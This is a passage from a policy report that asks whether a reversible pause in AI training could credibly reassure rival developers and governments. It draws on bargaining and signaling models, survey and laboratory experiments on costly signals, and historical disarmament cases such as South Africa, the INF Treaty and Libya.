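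They are too pessimistic, on their own assumptions, in presenting this as a way for the tied-hands solution to fail, because a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government will also stop a restrained one that turns aggressive. The one-in-ten limit applies when the rival was relying on what the signal revealed about intentions, or when the new leaders want dominance more than the designers of the penalty allowed for. A change in a government's intentions is therefore a much greater danger to signals that only reveal those intentions than to arrangements that change what the government stands to gain.

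By the same arithmetic, a less certain rival needs less reassurance. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would abuse it. The combined chance is 15 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent limit. A signal that halved the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse would lower the combined chance to 7.5 per cent. The United States could then keep the peace without proving its good intentions. It would need much stronger evidence if the rival were sure that the advantage was possible and close.

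Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, none of which they expect to be enough alone. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and ask developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Regular diplomacy could show a rival whether American aims were changing.

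Patell and Guest also describe more drastic arrangements. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A deposit returned on a fixed date would be weaker, because an aggressive government could wait to get it back and then act. Keeping chips abroad avoids that problem, but a country with overwhelming military power might take them by force, or might consider them worth less than what it could gain by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or even depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful.

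Another possibility is to lock important American assets automatically after a first strike. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A government might go further and make the abuse impossible, for example by building only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. A rival would have to know that the declared systems were harmless and would not help to build dangerous successors, and that there were no secret systems, before it could believe such a guarantee.

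### Which of these results apply to a pause

The finding that sunk and installment costs can never separate the types does not fully apply here, because it assumes that a signal of a given size hurts both types equally. A week's delay may hurt an aggressive developer more than a restrained one. Adding this difference to the game makes separation possible, but only if the delay hurts the aggressive side at least *1 + V<sub>D</sub>/c* times as much as the restrained side. With the numbers above, that is five times as much, and it would rise to a hundred times if the prize grew from 40 to 990. A pause can therefore be informative while the stakes are moderate, but a rival may learn almost nothing from the same pause once one side is close to a decisive lead.

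A shift in power seems to undermine a pause less than it undermines a promise about how to use AI. If training really stops, rivals can retaliate for a little longer, and penalties stay effective. This benefit shrinks if the developer uses the pause to collect chips and find better training methods, because its power may then jump when the pause ends.

A change of leaders is at least as serious a problem, because a successor can end a reversible pause in days. Even the same leaders may reconsider when competitors move faster, as Anthropic's did when they abandoned their earlier pledge. A short pause leaves less time for either to happen. If there were a 2 per cent chance each month that the leadership decided to race, the total chance would be about 3 per cent over six weeks and 38 per cent over two years.

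The limit of one in ten would also be too high for a rival deciding how to answer a pause. It came from comparing the loss of independence with the harm of a war, but this rival could instead carry on training, which would harm it much less. If it would lose 1 unit by carrying on and 100 by trusting a cheat, it will tolerate only a 1 per cent chance of being cheated. Persuading Beijing not to attack is therefore easier than persuading it to slow down. A reversible Chinese pause would reduce this difference in difficulty by limiting what China could lose.

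### Why full information may not be enough

The report has so far treated distrust as a lack of information. But *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that two sides can know everything relevant about each other and still fail to agree if power between them is about to shift. So even if Beijing could read American leaders' minds and found them sincere, the problem might remain.

A declining state and a rising one would both gain by avoiding a war, because war destroys part of what they are disputing. The rising state can offer the other a generous share now and promise more later. But once it is strong, it will have no reason to keep that promise, and both states know this. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

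Powell has the two states divide a pie of size 1 in every period. They value next period's pie at a fraction *δ* of this period's, and the whole stream is worth *B*. The amount that the rising state could secure by force is *M<sub>1</sub>(t)* now and *M<sub>1</sub>(t+1)* in the next period, and the declining state could secure *M<sub>2</sub>(t)* now. The most the rising state can credibly offer is all of today's pie, plus whatever will be left later once it has taken what its new strength allows. That comes to *1 + δ[B − M<sub>1</sub>(t+1)]*. If *M<sub>2</sub>(t)* is larger, the declining state prefers force. Rearranged, bargaining fails when

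*δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>1</sub>(t) > B − [M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t)]*.

In the simplest version of the model, a war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by *Δ*. Very patient states will fight if *Δ(1 − d) > d*. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

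A nuclear war would destroy so much that only a large expected shift would meet Powell's condition. But the condition covers any wasteful way of securing a share, and Powell also applies it to coups and civil wars. An AI race is wasteful, though much less so than a war. If racing wasted only 5 per cent of what was at stake, an expected shift of little more than 5 percentage points would be enough to push a rival into racing, however sincere the other side was.

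More information can make conflict more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that he wanted more than it would concede. A laboratory that opened its plans to a competitor might reveal that it was cautious, or that its next model would soon be far ahead of the competitor's.

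One answer is for the rising side to slow its own rise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why states facing this problem do not reduce the power they expect to have, and noted that some do, by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes. A pause in training is an attempt to do the same. It works only if the rival then expects a smaller shift in power, and a rival that knows training can restart next week may expect the same shift a few weeks later. The pause would help more if the rival used those weeks to catch up, or if the two sides used them to agree on something harder to undo.

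### The power to resume is also the power to punish

Rivals can sometimes keep to an agreement without trusting each other's intentions or binding themselves, because each expects the other to retaliate if it cheats. This requires a game that they play repeatedly. In the notation used by Axelrod (2000), a side that races while the other holds back receives *T*, and the other receives *S*. Both receive *R* if they both hold back and *P* if they both race, with *T > R > P > S*.

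Suppose both laboratories have paused, and each will restart for good as soon as it notices that the other has cheated. It takes *L* periods to notice and respond. As before, *δ* is the value of a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if the developer is impatient, or if the game may be over by then. Holding back for ever is worth

*R/(1 − δ)*.

A cheat receives *T* for *L* periods and *P* in every period after that, which is worth

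*[T(1 − δ<sup>L</sup>) + Pδ<sup>L</sup>]/(1 − δ)*.

Holding back is at least as good when *R ≥ T − δ<sup>L</sup>(T − P)*, or

*δ<sup>L</sup> ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)*.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derived the equivalent condition for a continuous-time game. He observed that if states could detect and respond to cheating instantly, they would gain nothing from it and would have no enforcement problem.

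With *R* at 3 and *P* at 1, the lowest value of *δ* that supports mutual restraint is:

| Payoff from cheating (*T*) | Response after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 201 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The strongest theoretical case for a reversible pause is that it lets one side respond if the other cheats. If an American laboratory destroyed its chips and a Chinese one only stopped training, the Chinese laboratory could restart and collect *T* indefinitely, because the American one could not respond. However patient the Chinese laboratory was, it would have no reason to hold back. If the American laboratory could restart within days, the Chinese one would gain from cheating only until the Americans noticed and responded. The ability to restart weakens the pause as a signal, but it also gives the other side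 a reason to stay paused.

When pauses are repeated, it also matters less whether the laboratory is cautious or racing. A racing developer that would exploit a single pause may keep to a repeated one because it fears its rival's response. The rival needs to know how patient the developer is and how quickly each would notice the other's cheating, which may be easier to judge than the developer's intentions.

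Rivals can still punish cheating during a pause even if neither can restart immediately. If both sides needed three months to restart and one noticed the other's cheating after a month, the cheat would resume work after three months and its rival after four. The cheat would lead by one month, the same as if both could restart immediately. Two rivals could therefore both give up the ability to restart immediately without losing the power to punish each other, but it would be dangerous for one side to give it up alone.

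The condition depends on permanent retaliation, so a false alarm would end the arrangement. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed that reciprocity requires each side to tell cooperation from defection. A milder strategy, such as matching the rival's last move, would recover more easily from a mistake, but two sides using it can still get stuck retaliating against each other after an error.

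Unequal agreements are also harder to keep, because the side that is behind when everyone stops has much more reason to cheat. If a freeze preserves an American lead, mutual restraint might be worth 4.5 to the American side and 1.5 to the Chinese side. With *T* at 5, *P* at 1 and a response after one period, the American side would need a *δ* of only 0.125, while the Chinese side would need 0.875.

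Rivals also have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and patience can delay agreement. In Fearon's model, two states each hold out for the version of a deal they prefer. The more they care about the future, the more a good deal is worth to them, and the longer they wait for the other to give in. Halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay. Fearon applies the same reasoning to short-lived agreements, such as central banks' efforts to steady a currency, where bargaining tends to be brief because less is at stake. A temporary pause should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent limit, although rivals may have to bargain again each time they renew it.

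### When one defection could decide the race

The table shows that repetition quickly becomes less effective at sustaining restraint as the stakes grow. When cheating yields 5, a developer can value next month half as much as this month and still have reason to hold back. When cheating yields 21, the required *δ* rises to 0.9. A developer that saw more than a one-in-ten chance each month of the race ending would fall short of that, even if it were otherwise perfectly patient. Faster progress therefore weakens the case for restraint both by raising the reward for cheating and by making a long future of mutual restraint less likely.

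A decisive lead creates a worse problem than a large *T*. The formula assumes that the cheat's payoff falls back to *P* once the rival responds, but the rival may by then be too weak to retaliate effectively. Fearon warned that conditional retaliation can fail in this way if what happens today changes bargaining power tomorrow.

Suppose in the example that *T* is 5 and that a cheat has some chance of winning permanently before the rival responds, which would be worth 21 in every later period. If that chance is 5 per cent, the cheat's average payoff after the response rises from 1 to 2, and the required *δ* rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when *L* is 1. If the chance is 10 per cent, the average reaches 3, the same as the payoff from restraint, so no amount of patience would support a pause.

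The power to resume training is most useful while a rival could still catch up after another had trained undetected for several months. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition may fit ordinary competition between them reasonably well. It would no longer hold if a short burst of training could produce a model that improved its successors much faster than the rival's engineers could catch up. Rivals who disagree about how soon that could happen will also disagree about whether a reversible pause is safe.

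### Starting with small steps

*S*, the payoff of the side that is cheated, does not appear in the condition for sustaining restraint, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to stop first. If *S* is 0, a developer that pauses loses 1 unit per period compared with mutual racing while its rival keeps racing, and gains 2 per period if its rival joins in. Ignoring discounting, a two-period trial pause would break even if it had a one-in-ten chance of starting ten periods of mutual restraint.

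In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, a strategy built on this kind of limited risk. One Cold War power would begin an arms race in reverse by announcing a conciliatory step and carrying it out without waiting for a bargain. It would take larger risks only as the other side responded. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, the steps were to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay, adds that a step should invite a response without insisting on one, and should never be too large for the other side to match.

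An AI developer could follow this plan by announcing a two-week halt, inviting competitors to match it, and offering a six-week halt if they did. Advance notice would give competitors time to prepare a response. It would also make it a little harder for the developer to halt for its own convenience and later claim that the halt was a concession.

Critics have doubted whether a rival would understand such steps or have any reason to answer them. The 1965 essay's subtitle called unilateral initiatives "a strategy in search of a theory". *Arms Races and Cooperation*, which compares unilateral action with tacit bargaining and formal negotiation, lists several ways efforts to slow an arms race can go wrong. States may misrepresent their aims, gather poor intelligence, misread what they see or fail to control their own organisations. An AI laboratory could also fail to control its own organisation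 if its chief executive announced a halt but one team kept training models.

Small steps are also easy for a racing developer to copy, so repeating them does not always help a rival tell whether a developer is cautious or racing. Suppose a cautious developer takes each step with probability 0.8 and a racing one with probability 0.6. A rival that is initially 30 per cent sure that the developer is cautious would be about 58 per cent sure after four steps and 81 per cent sure after eight, provided that a racing developer would decide afresh each time. If a racing developer would instead plan from the start to take every small step and then exploit the first large one, the rival would learn no more from all eight steps than from the first.

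Powell's analysis is more favourable to moving gradually. He discusses a model in which states bargain over territory that provides military strength, so each concession weakens the state that makes it. The states never fight as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power. They may fight if one more concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes the balance. In his own version, in which war destroys a fixed share of the prize, the jump in power must be fairly large for the states to fight, at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize.

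A series of short pauses that cut a developer's lead from six months to five and then to four would resemble the smooth case. The equivalent of the mountain pass would be a training run that gave the side completing it a permanent lead. Osgood's method would have to produce something stronger than another reversible pause before either side reached that run, while both could still retaliate.

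## What experiments show about how people read costly signals

The models in the last two sections assume that a rival can see what a developer gives up by pausing and work out what kind of developer would do that. Political scientists have tested similar assumptions by asking people to send signals or to judge signals sent by others. Most of these experiments are about threats, and most of the people judging the signals were Americans. Senders have tended to behave as the theory predicts, but receivers have done so less reliably.

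### Senders follow the theory more closely than receivers

Quek (2016, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*) ran three controlled experiments on sunk costs. Quek randomly made some senders more resolved than others and let them pay to back up a threat. The resolved senders paid more often, as costly signaling theory predicts. But receivers were about as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid, contrary to what senders expected. Quek calls this a "sender-receiver gap".

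The later article that named installment and reducible costs describes the earlier games in more detail. They were played for real rewards, online and at MIT, and the signal cost 2 on a scale of 0 to 10. Quek had set the payoffs so that only a resolved sender should pay, so a receiver who reasoned as theorists do would have treated payment as proof of resolve. Free threats worked surprisingly well, deterring 51 per cent of the online receivers who got one and 56 per cent of those at MIT.

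A developer that gives up six weeks of training may believe that it has told its rivals something important. The resolved senders in Quek's experiment presumably believed the same about the money they spent, but it gained them little.

Receivers can also make nearly the opposite mistake. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) found that people put more trust in promises that took more effort to send, although the senders of these promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not think the laborious promises were more likely to be honest. Perhaps they felt that the effort deserved something in return.

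If rival firms behaved like Bradley's recipients, they might respond to a burdensome pause with some restraint, even if they learned nothing from it about the developer's intentions. A developer intent on racing would benefit from such a pause in the same way. A security ministry is probably less easily swayed by effort than a volunteer in an experiment.

### Large costs persuade, but small ones mostly do not

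Quek's later article also tested all four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about two invented countries, X and Z, which were disputing a piece of territory. X threatened war unless Z withdrew. Each respondent learned that the threat carried one kind of cost, and that its size was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They then rated X's likelihood of carrying out the threat from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). There were twelve groups of roughly 140 people, with these average ratings:

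| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Gain from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

High costs made the threat more believable in three of the four experiments. The exception was installment costs, where chance could easily explain the gain of 0.35 (p = 0.147). A high installment cost scored better than a low one (p = 0.040), but Quek made twelve comparisons, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one of every 25.

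This is discouraging for a reversible pause, which begins as an installment cost. Quek suggests that receivers discount a future cost, and discount it further if the sender might not pay it. The respondents had little reason to apply the second discount because they read that X *would* pay the full amount over time, but a rival watching a reversible pause has reason to apply both.

Reducible costs did best and were the only kind to help at the low level. Quek guesses that people find it natural for someone to carry out a threat to get their money back. If the same is true of promises, a returnable deposit might persuade more people than simply losing the same amount.

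But comparisons within each row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the wording of each experiment evidently affected people's ratings a good deal. The four free threats should have seemed about equally believable, since none carried a cost for X, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That difference is larger than three of the four gains from raising the cost. A threat with a small reducible cost, rated 4.04, was no more convincing than a free threat in the tied-hands wording.

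In the other three experiments, low-cost threats scored slightly below free ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that small costs did not help. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, since respondents knew that X could have chosen to pay more. A two-week halt in one kind of training might similarly draw a rival's attention to all the training the developer did not stop.

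The results also suggest one reason why receivers in the 2016 games were unmoved. The signal there cost 2, an amount that also failed to impress people in the later survey. In theory, the small size of the cost should not have mattered, because an unresolved sender had no reason to pay even 2. Receivers may have focused on how large the cost was instead of whether an unresolved sender would have paid it.

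Respondents in the later survey could not easily have asked that, because Quek did not tell them how much X valued the territory. A rival would likewise find it hard to judge how much a racing developer would have lost by pausing. It may therefore rely on the apparent size of the sacrifice, which is easier to judge but less informative.

### When people believe a promise of restraint

Any threat has to come with a promise that a side which gives way will be left alone. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro studied that promise in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader promised peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused.

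The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether China, after dividing another group of islands with Vietnam in 2020, had kept to the deal for five years or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged whether China would challenge American forces in the region even if the United States gave up the islands.

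China's record of keeping the earlier deal raised confidence in its promise by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Chinese military superiority lowered it by about 0.21 points. Respondents who read about the good record were about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. These effects are real but modest. The record by itself accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted the promise.

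The same record did not make China's threat less believable. Cebul and colleagues found that a sender can gain a reputation for restraint without losing its reputation for resolve, which should encourage a developer that fears restraint will make it look weak.

A developer pausing for the first time has no such record, though, and Anthropic's position is harder still because it abandoned an earlier pledge. Developers could build a record by announcing pauses with fixed dates and keeping to them. Resuming on the announced date would then count in their favour. The finding about power is less helpful to American developers, whose lead over China may make their promises harder to believe. But the promise in this study came with a demand for territory, and people may be more willing to believe a developer that stops without demanding anything.

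The order of cooperative steps may also matter. For the preliminary working paper *Patterns of Cooperation and Public Opinion on Rapprochement*, Han and Chadefaux (2026) surveyed 2,324 American adults between July and September 2025. Respondents read about a possible reduction of tension in the South China Sea in 2028. Four versions of the scenario described the same overall amount of Chinese cooperation, but it was steady in one, erratic in another, rising in a third and falling in the fourth. A fifth version mentioned cooperation without giving a pattern, and a sixth did not mention cooperation.

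Any cooperation made people more hopeful about China's future behaviour and more willing to reduce American naval deployments. Steady cooperation had more effect than erratic cooperation, and rising cooperation had more effect than falling cooperation. The erratic and falling patterns had less effect than the version with no pattern. The advantage of rising cooperation fits Osgood's plan of small steps that grow larger. A company that halts whenever an accident forces it to and restarts when the repair is finished will look more like the erratic case.

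### When both sides have to take the risk

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) used a laboratory game to test Kydd's claim that trustworthy players can always find a suitable reassuring step. Unlike survey respondents, players in a laboratory game can lose money if they trust the wrong player.

In each of the game's two rounds, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is benign, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Kydd's model predicts that reassurance works best when the first round has moderate stakes, because a reassuring step can be too small or too large.

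Reassurance did work best there, but by much less than the model predicted. Even under the best conditions, a cooperative first move left the other player quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players often competed. Players who began with little trust also found it considerably harder to cooperate, whereas in Kydd's model low trust should not be an obstacle, because the players can begin with a smaller step.

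The size of that step may be part of the difficulty. In the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to explain the game, a player gets 2 from its favourite outcome, 1 from its second favourite and 0 if nobody cooperates, and loses 1 if it is exploited. If each player thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is benign, the first round will separate the types if its stakes are between 60 and 150 per cent of the second round's. If that chance is only 10 per cent, the stakes have to be between 20 and 25 per cent, which leaves the distrustful players very little room for error.

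Chinese and American developers would be looking for a similar step without knowing each other's payoffs. The less they trusted each other initially, the more likely they would be to choose a pause that was too short to reassure anyone or too long for a cautious developer to risk. Yoder and Haynes suggest that psychological biases explain why people cooperate less than the model predicts. If so, developers might fail to reassure each other even with a pause of the right length.

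### Receivers who already distrust the sender

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were least likely to change the minds of sceptics, who most needed reassurance, and so drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to *motivated scepticism*, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs and dismiss information that does not. In these experiments, the cost of a signal depended partly on the observer, whereas theorists usually treat it as a property of the signal itself.

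Two receivers' beliefs can diverge in this way even if both follow Bayes' rule. Suppose they agree that a cautious developer would pause with probability 0.8. The first is 60 per cent sure that the developer is cautious, and thinks a racing one would pause with probability 0.2. The second is 20 per cent sure, and thinks a racing developer would pause with probability 0.7 because the publicity would be useful. After a pause, the first is about 86 per cent sure that the developer is cautious and the second about 22 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to more than 60.

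Many people who accuse American laboratories of wanting a protected monopoly probably reason like the second receiver. To change their minds, a developer would have to take a step that made no sense for a company seeking a monopoly. Han and Chadefaux cite an earlier finding that costly cuts in military spending may not reassure people when an enemy makes them, though similar cuts by an ally can matter.

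### How far the results apply to an AI pause

Leaders might read signals differently from the public. Cebul and colleagues cite research in which elites were more patient than ordinary citizens, and better at thinking ahead and seeing an opponent's point of view. But the results were similar when they looked only at respondents who more closely resembled policymakers. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon compared the public with members of the Israeli parliament in 2018. According to Quek, they found that both sinking costs and tying hands could make a threat more credible, and that the elite sample responded much as the public did. This is the best evidence that we can learn something about leaders from the surveys, but it too concerns threats.

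It is harder to say how well the results apply to China. Both surveys about China asked Americans to judge Chinese behaviour, but Chinese officials would have to judge a pause by an American laboratory. Quek cites research suggesting that leaders can face audience costs under authoritarian governments too. That research helps to explain whether Beijing could bind itself, but not how it would interpret an American attempt to do so. There appears to be no experiment in which Chinese officials or citizens judge American restraint in AI, and none in which respondents from any country judge a pause in AI training as a signal.

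Threats are also an imperfect guide to promises of restraint. Quek's respondents judged whether X would carry out a costly threat, while a rival assessing a pause must judge whether a developer will keep resisting the temptation to resume. Because audience costs tend to be weaker for assurances, the gain from tying hands may be smaller for a pause than in Quek's survey.

None of these experiments offered a decisive prize. The second round of Yoder and Haynes's game comes closest, because a player who cheats in it escapes punishment. The loser earns only a little less money, yet benign players still often failed to cooperate. A government that feared losing its independence would have far more reason for caution. But it might also study the evidence much more carefully than a paid volunteer, so it would not necessarily be less trusting.

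Perhaps the most important difference is that Quek told respondents what the signal cost, whereas a rival has to estimate the cost of a pause from outside and may come up with a much lower figure than the developer does. Suppose a developer makes a sacrifice worth 10 on Quek's scale, but its rival believes the work was due to stop anyway and puts the sacrifice at 2. If rivals responded as Quek's respondents did to sunk costs, the rating would be 2.99 instead of 4.27, and a free announcement would have done at least as well.

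A developer could try to close this gap by publishing its training schedule before the pause, so that others could see what it had put off. A schedule published afterwards would be easy to invent. But a racing developer could also publish an inflated schedule beforehand and then "postpone" a run it never meant to start. Purchase orders and customer contracts would be harder to inflate, but someone would have to check them, and a distrustful rival is more likely to believe an auditor it helped choose than one the developer hired.

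## Dismantled weapons: how credible was restraint that was hard to undo?

Quek told respondents how much a signal cost, but governments that watched a rival disarm had to estimate this themselves. They rarely took the destruction of weapons as proof of sincerity. A state that dismantles an arsenal usually gives up something valuable, loses an ability that would take time to rebuild, and lets outsiders check. Any of these might reassure a rival. In most of the best-known cases one of them was weak or missing, so the cases give some idea of how much each contributes.

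### South Africa disarmed in secret

By the end of 1989 South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. They were simple devices that fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, and by September 1991 workers had removed the uranium, melted it down and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The dates come from *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning the bombs. De Klerk told parliament about them on 24 March 1993.

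For three years the dismantling could not reassure anyone abroad, because nobody abroad knew about it. The evidence outsiders did see made them more suspicious. South Africa's first declaration to the IAEA included a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the later inspections, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that observers correctly traced it to a weapons programme. In 1992 the IAEA also reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium balances of two enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

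De Klerk's speech did not end these doubts. The CIA's *South Africa*, a declassified item on foreign reactions, mentions Australian praise for the government's candour but also concern that the government might be keeping a secret capability. The African National Congress, which took power the following year, doubted that all the bomb-grade uranium was gone.

South Africa did not give up much of value by dismantling its bombs. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the dismantling committee, put the programme's total cost at about $200 million over ten years, but keeping the bombs would not have recovered that money. The government lost only the value the bombs still had, and Stumpf thought they were superfluous and might become a liability now that Cuban troops no longer threatened from Angola. A less honest government could have dismantled five bombs and hidden the sixth without giving up any more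 than South Africa did.

Inspectors therefore had to reconstruct the whole programme. They used thousands of operating records to compare the uranium that had gone into the main enrichment plant with what had come out. Stumpf explains that this was difficult because more than 270 cylinders of waste uranium held far more of the explosive isotope than the bomb material did. Nobody had measured the cylinders precisely, so a modest error in the figures for the waste could look like a missing bomb. The inspectors also traced shipments between the Atomic Energy Corporation and the arms manufacturer, and matched the numbers on surviving parts to the log books for each bomb. In September 1993, after 21 months of checking records, the IAEA found the evidence consistent with South Africa's account. It took until 2010 to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

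South Africa had made verification harder by destroying so much evidence. Officials finished destroying most of the classified papers the day before de Klerk's speech, and they had kept no record of how they dismantled the first bomb. Burning blueprints makes a programme harder to restart, but it also makes it harder to prove what the programme contained. Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is to prevent the destruction of evidence they have not yet analysed.

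The bombs may also have survived longer than the official timetable suggests. Stumpf says the dismantling was essentially complete by June 1991. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, says the bombs stayed in storage until 1993, intact except for the uranium, so that the government could restart the programme. The IAEA team found the destruction only "nearly completed" in April 1993, which fits Kelley's version better. If Kelley is right, South Africa spent well over a year in much the same position as a developer with an idle data centre. It had the hardware and many of the staff, and the uranium was about 15 kilometres away, although inspectors were by then counting it.

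South Africa kept the uranium after dismantling its weapons. In 2015 it still had about 485 pounds (220 kilograms), enough for half a dozen bombs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*. Successive South African presidents had refused American requests to hand it over. American officials mainly feared theft. The center's *Nuclear Waste*, which drew on interviews with more than 65 officials, experts and others, reported that no current or former American official had expressed concern that South Africa wanted to rebuild its weapons. The United States had come to trust South Africa's intentions even though the country kept the part of a bomb that is hardest to make.

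### The INF Treaty put inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the summary in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

Although the Soviet Union was sacrificing more, the United States wanted further proof of Soviet good faith. The United States proposed comprehensive verification in March 1987, and by July the Soviet Union had accepted parts of the plan in principle, including inspections on its own territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the summer of 1988, American inspectors had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet facilities and check the declared inventory. They then watched Soviet crews destroy every item and signed a report only when completely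 satisfied, according to an inspection official's account published by the National Academies. Crews blew up and burned most of the missiles or cut them in half. They destroyed the last of 654 truck-launched SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows the American and Soviet team leaders signing the report together.

The treaty let both countries keep the nuclear charges and guidance systems, which they could remove before destroying a missile. The Votkinsk factory, which had made the SS-20, also went on making the SS-25, a slightly larger intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. According to The Moscow Times (2012), American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for 13 years to make sure that nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside an SS-25.

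The Soviet Union could probably have started making SS-20s again fairly quickly, since it still had a working missile factory and the people who ran it, but it would have had trouble hiding this from the inspectors. A developer that left its chips in place but let a rival's inspectors monitor them would offer a similar kind of reassurance.

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* recounts that the United States complained from at least 2013 that Russia was breaking the treaty, and withdrew in 2019. By then the leaders who had signed it were long out of office, and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

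### Libya shipped its programme abroad

In December 2003 Libya announced it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The following month, an aircraft took 55,000 pounds of nuclear and missile equipment to Tennessee (UPI, 2004). In March an American ship collected another 55 truckloads (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014).

Libya was still far from having a bomb. It had centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and thousands of spare components, but the Arms Control Association reported that it had no working enrichment plant. In October, Western governments had also seized a large shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Kelley calls the programme "failing" and thinks Libya feared it might be the next country invaded after Iraq. Libya gave up the equipment under that pressure, so its decision did not show what it would have done without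 the pressure.

Some of Libya's disclosures revealed more about its intentions. It handed over drawings for a nuclear bomb that Western intelligence agencies had not known about. When a container of centrifuge parts that had escaped the October seizure arrived in March 2004, Libya reported it to the IAEA, according to Business Recorder. A government that planned to restart would have had good reason to hide both. However, the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* describes a later IAEA report suggesting that Libya had at first left out some of its attempts to buy nuclear technology.

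Washington was satisfied enough to begin easing sanctions in September 2004. Kelley says Libya then quickly stopped cooperating because it had what it wanted. By that time the centrifuges were in Tennessee, so it mattered less whether Libya's intentions had changed.

Libya did keep some useful material and equipment, including about 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate in a desert warehouse. Some missile factories had furnaces that engineers could have adapted to melt uranium, and the IAEA soon stopped inspecting those factories because they handled no nuclear material. No one could tell whether other copies of the bomb drawings existed. An inspector who watched a developer delete its model weights would have the same difficulty ruling out other copies.

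### The United States gave up biological weapons without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the advanced programme the United States had by then, with a laboratory at Fort Detrick and an open-air testing site in Utah. The army destroyed its biological weapons over the next few years. The United States kept a defensive research programme, its chemical weapons and its nuclear arsenal, which could still deter an attack. No Soviet inspectors checked any of this, and the 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections.

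The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its work. A National Defense University paper describes high-level decisions that in effect created a new programme.

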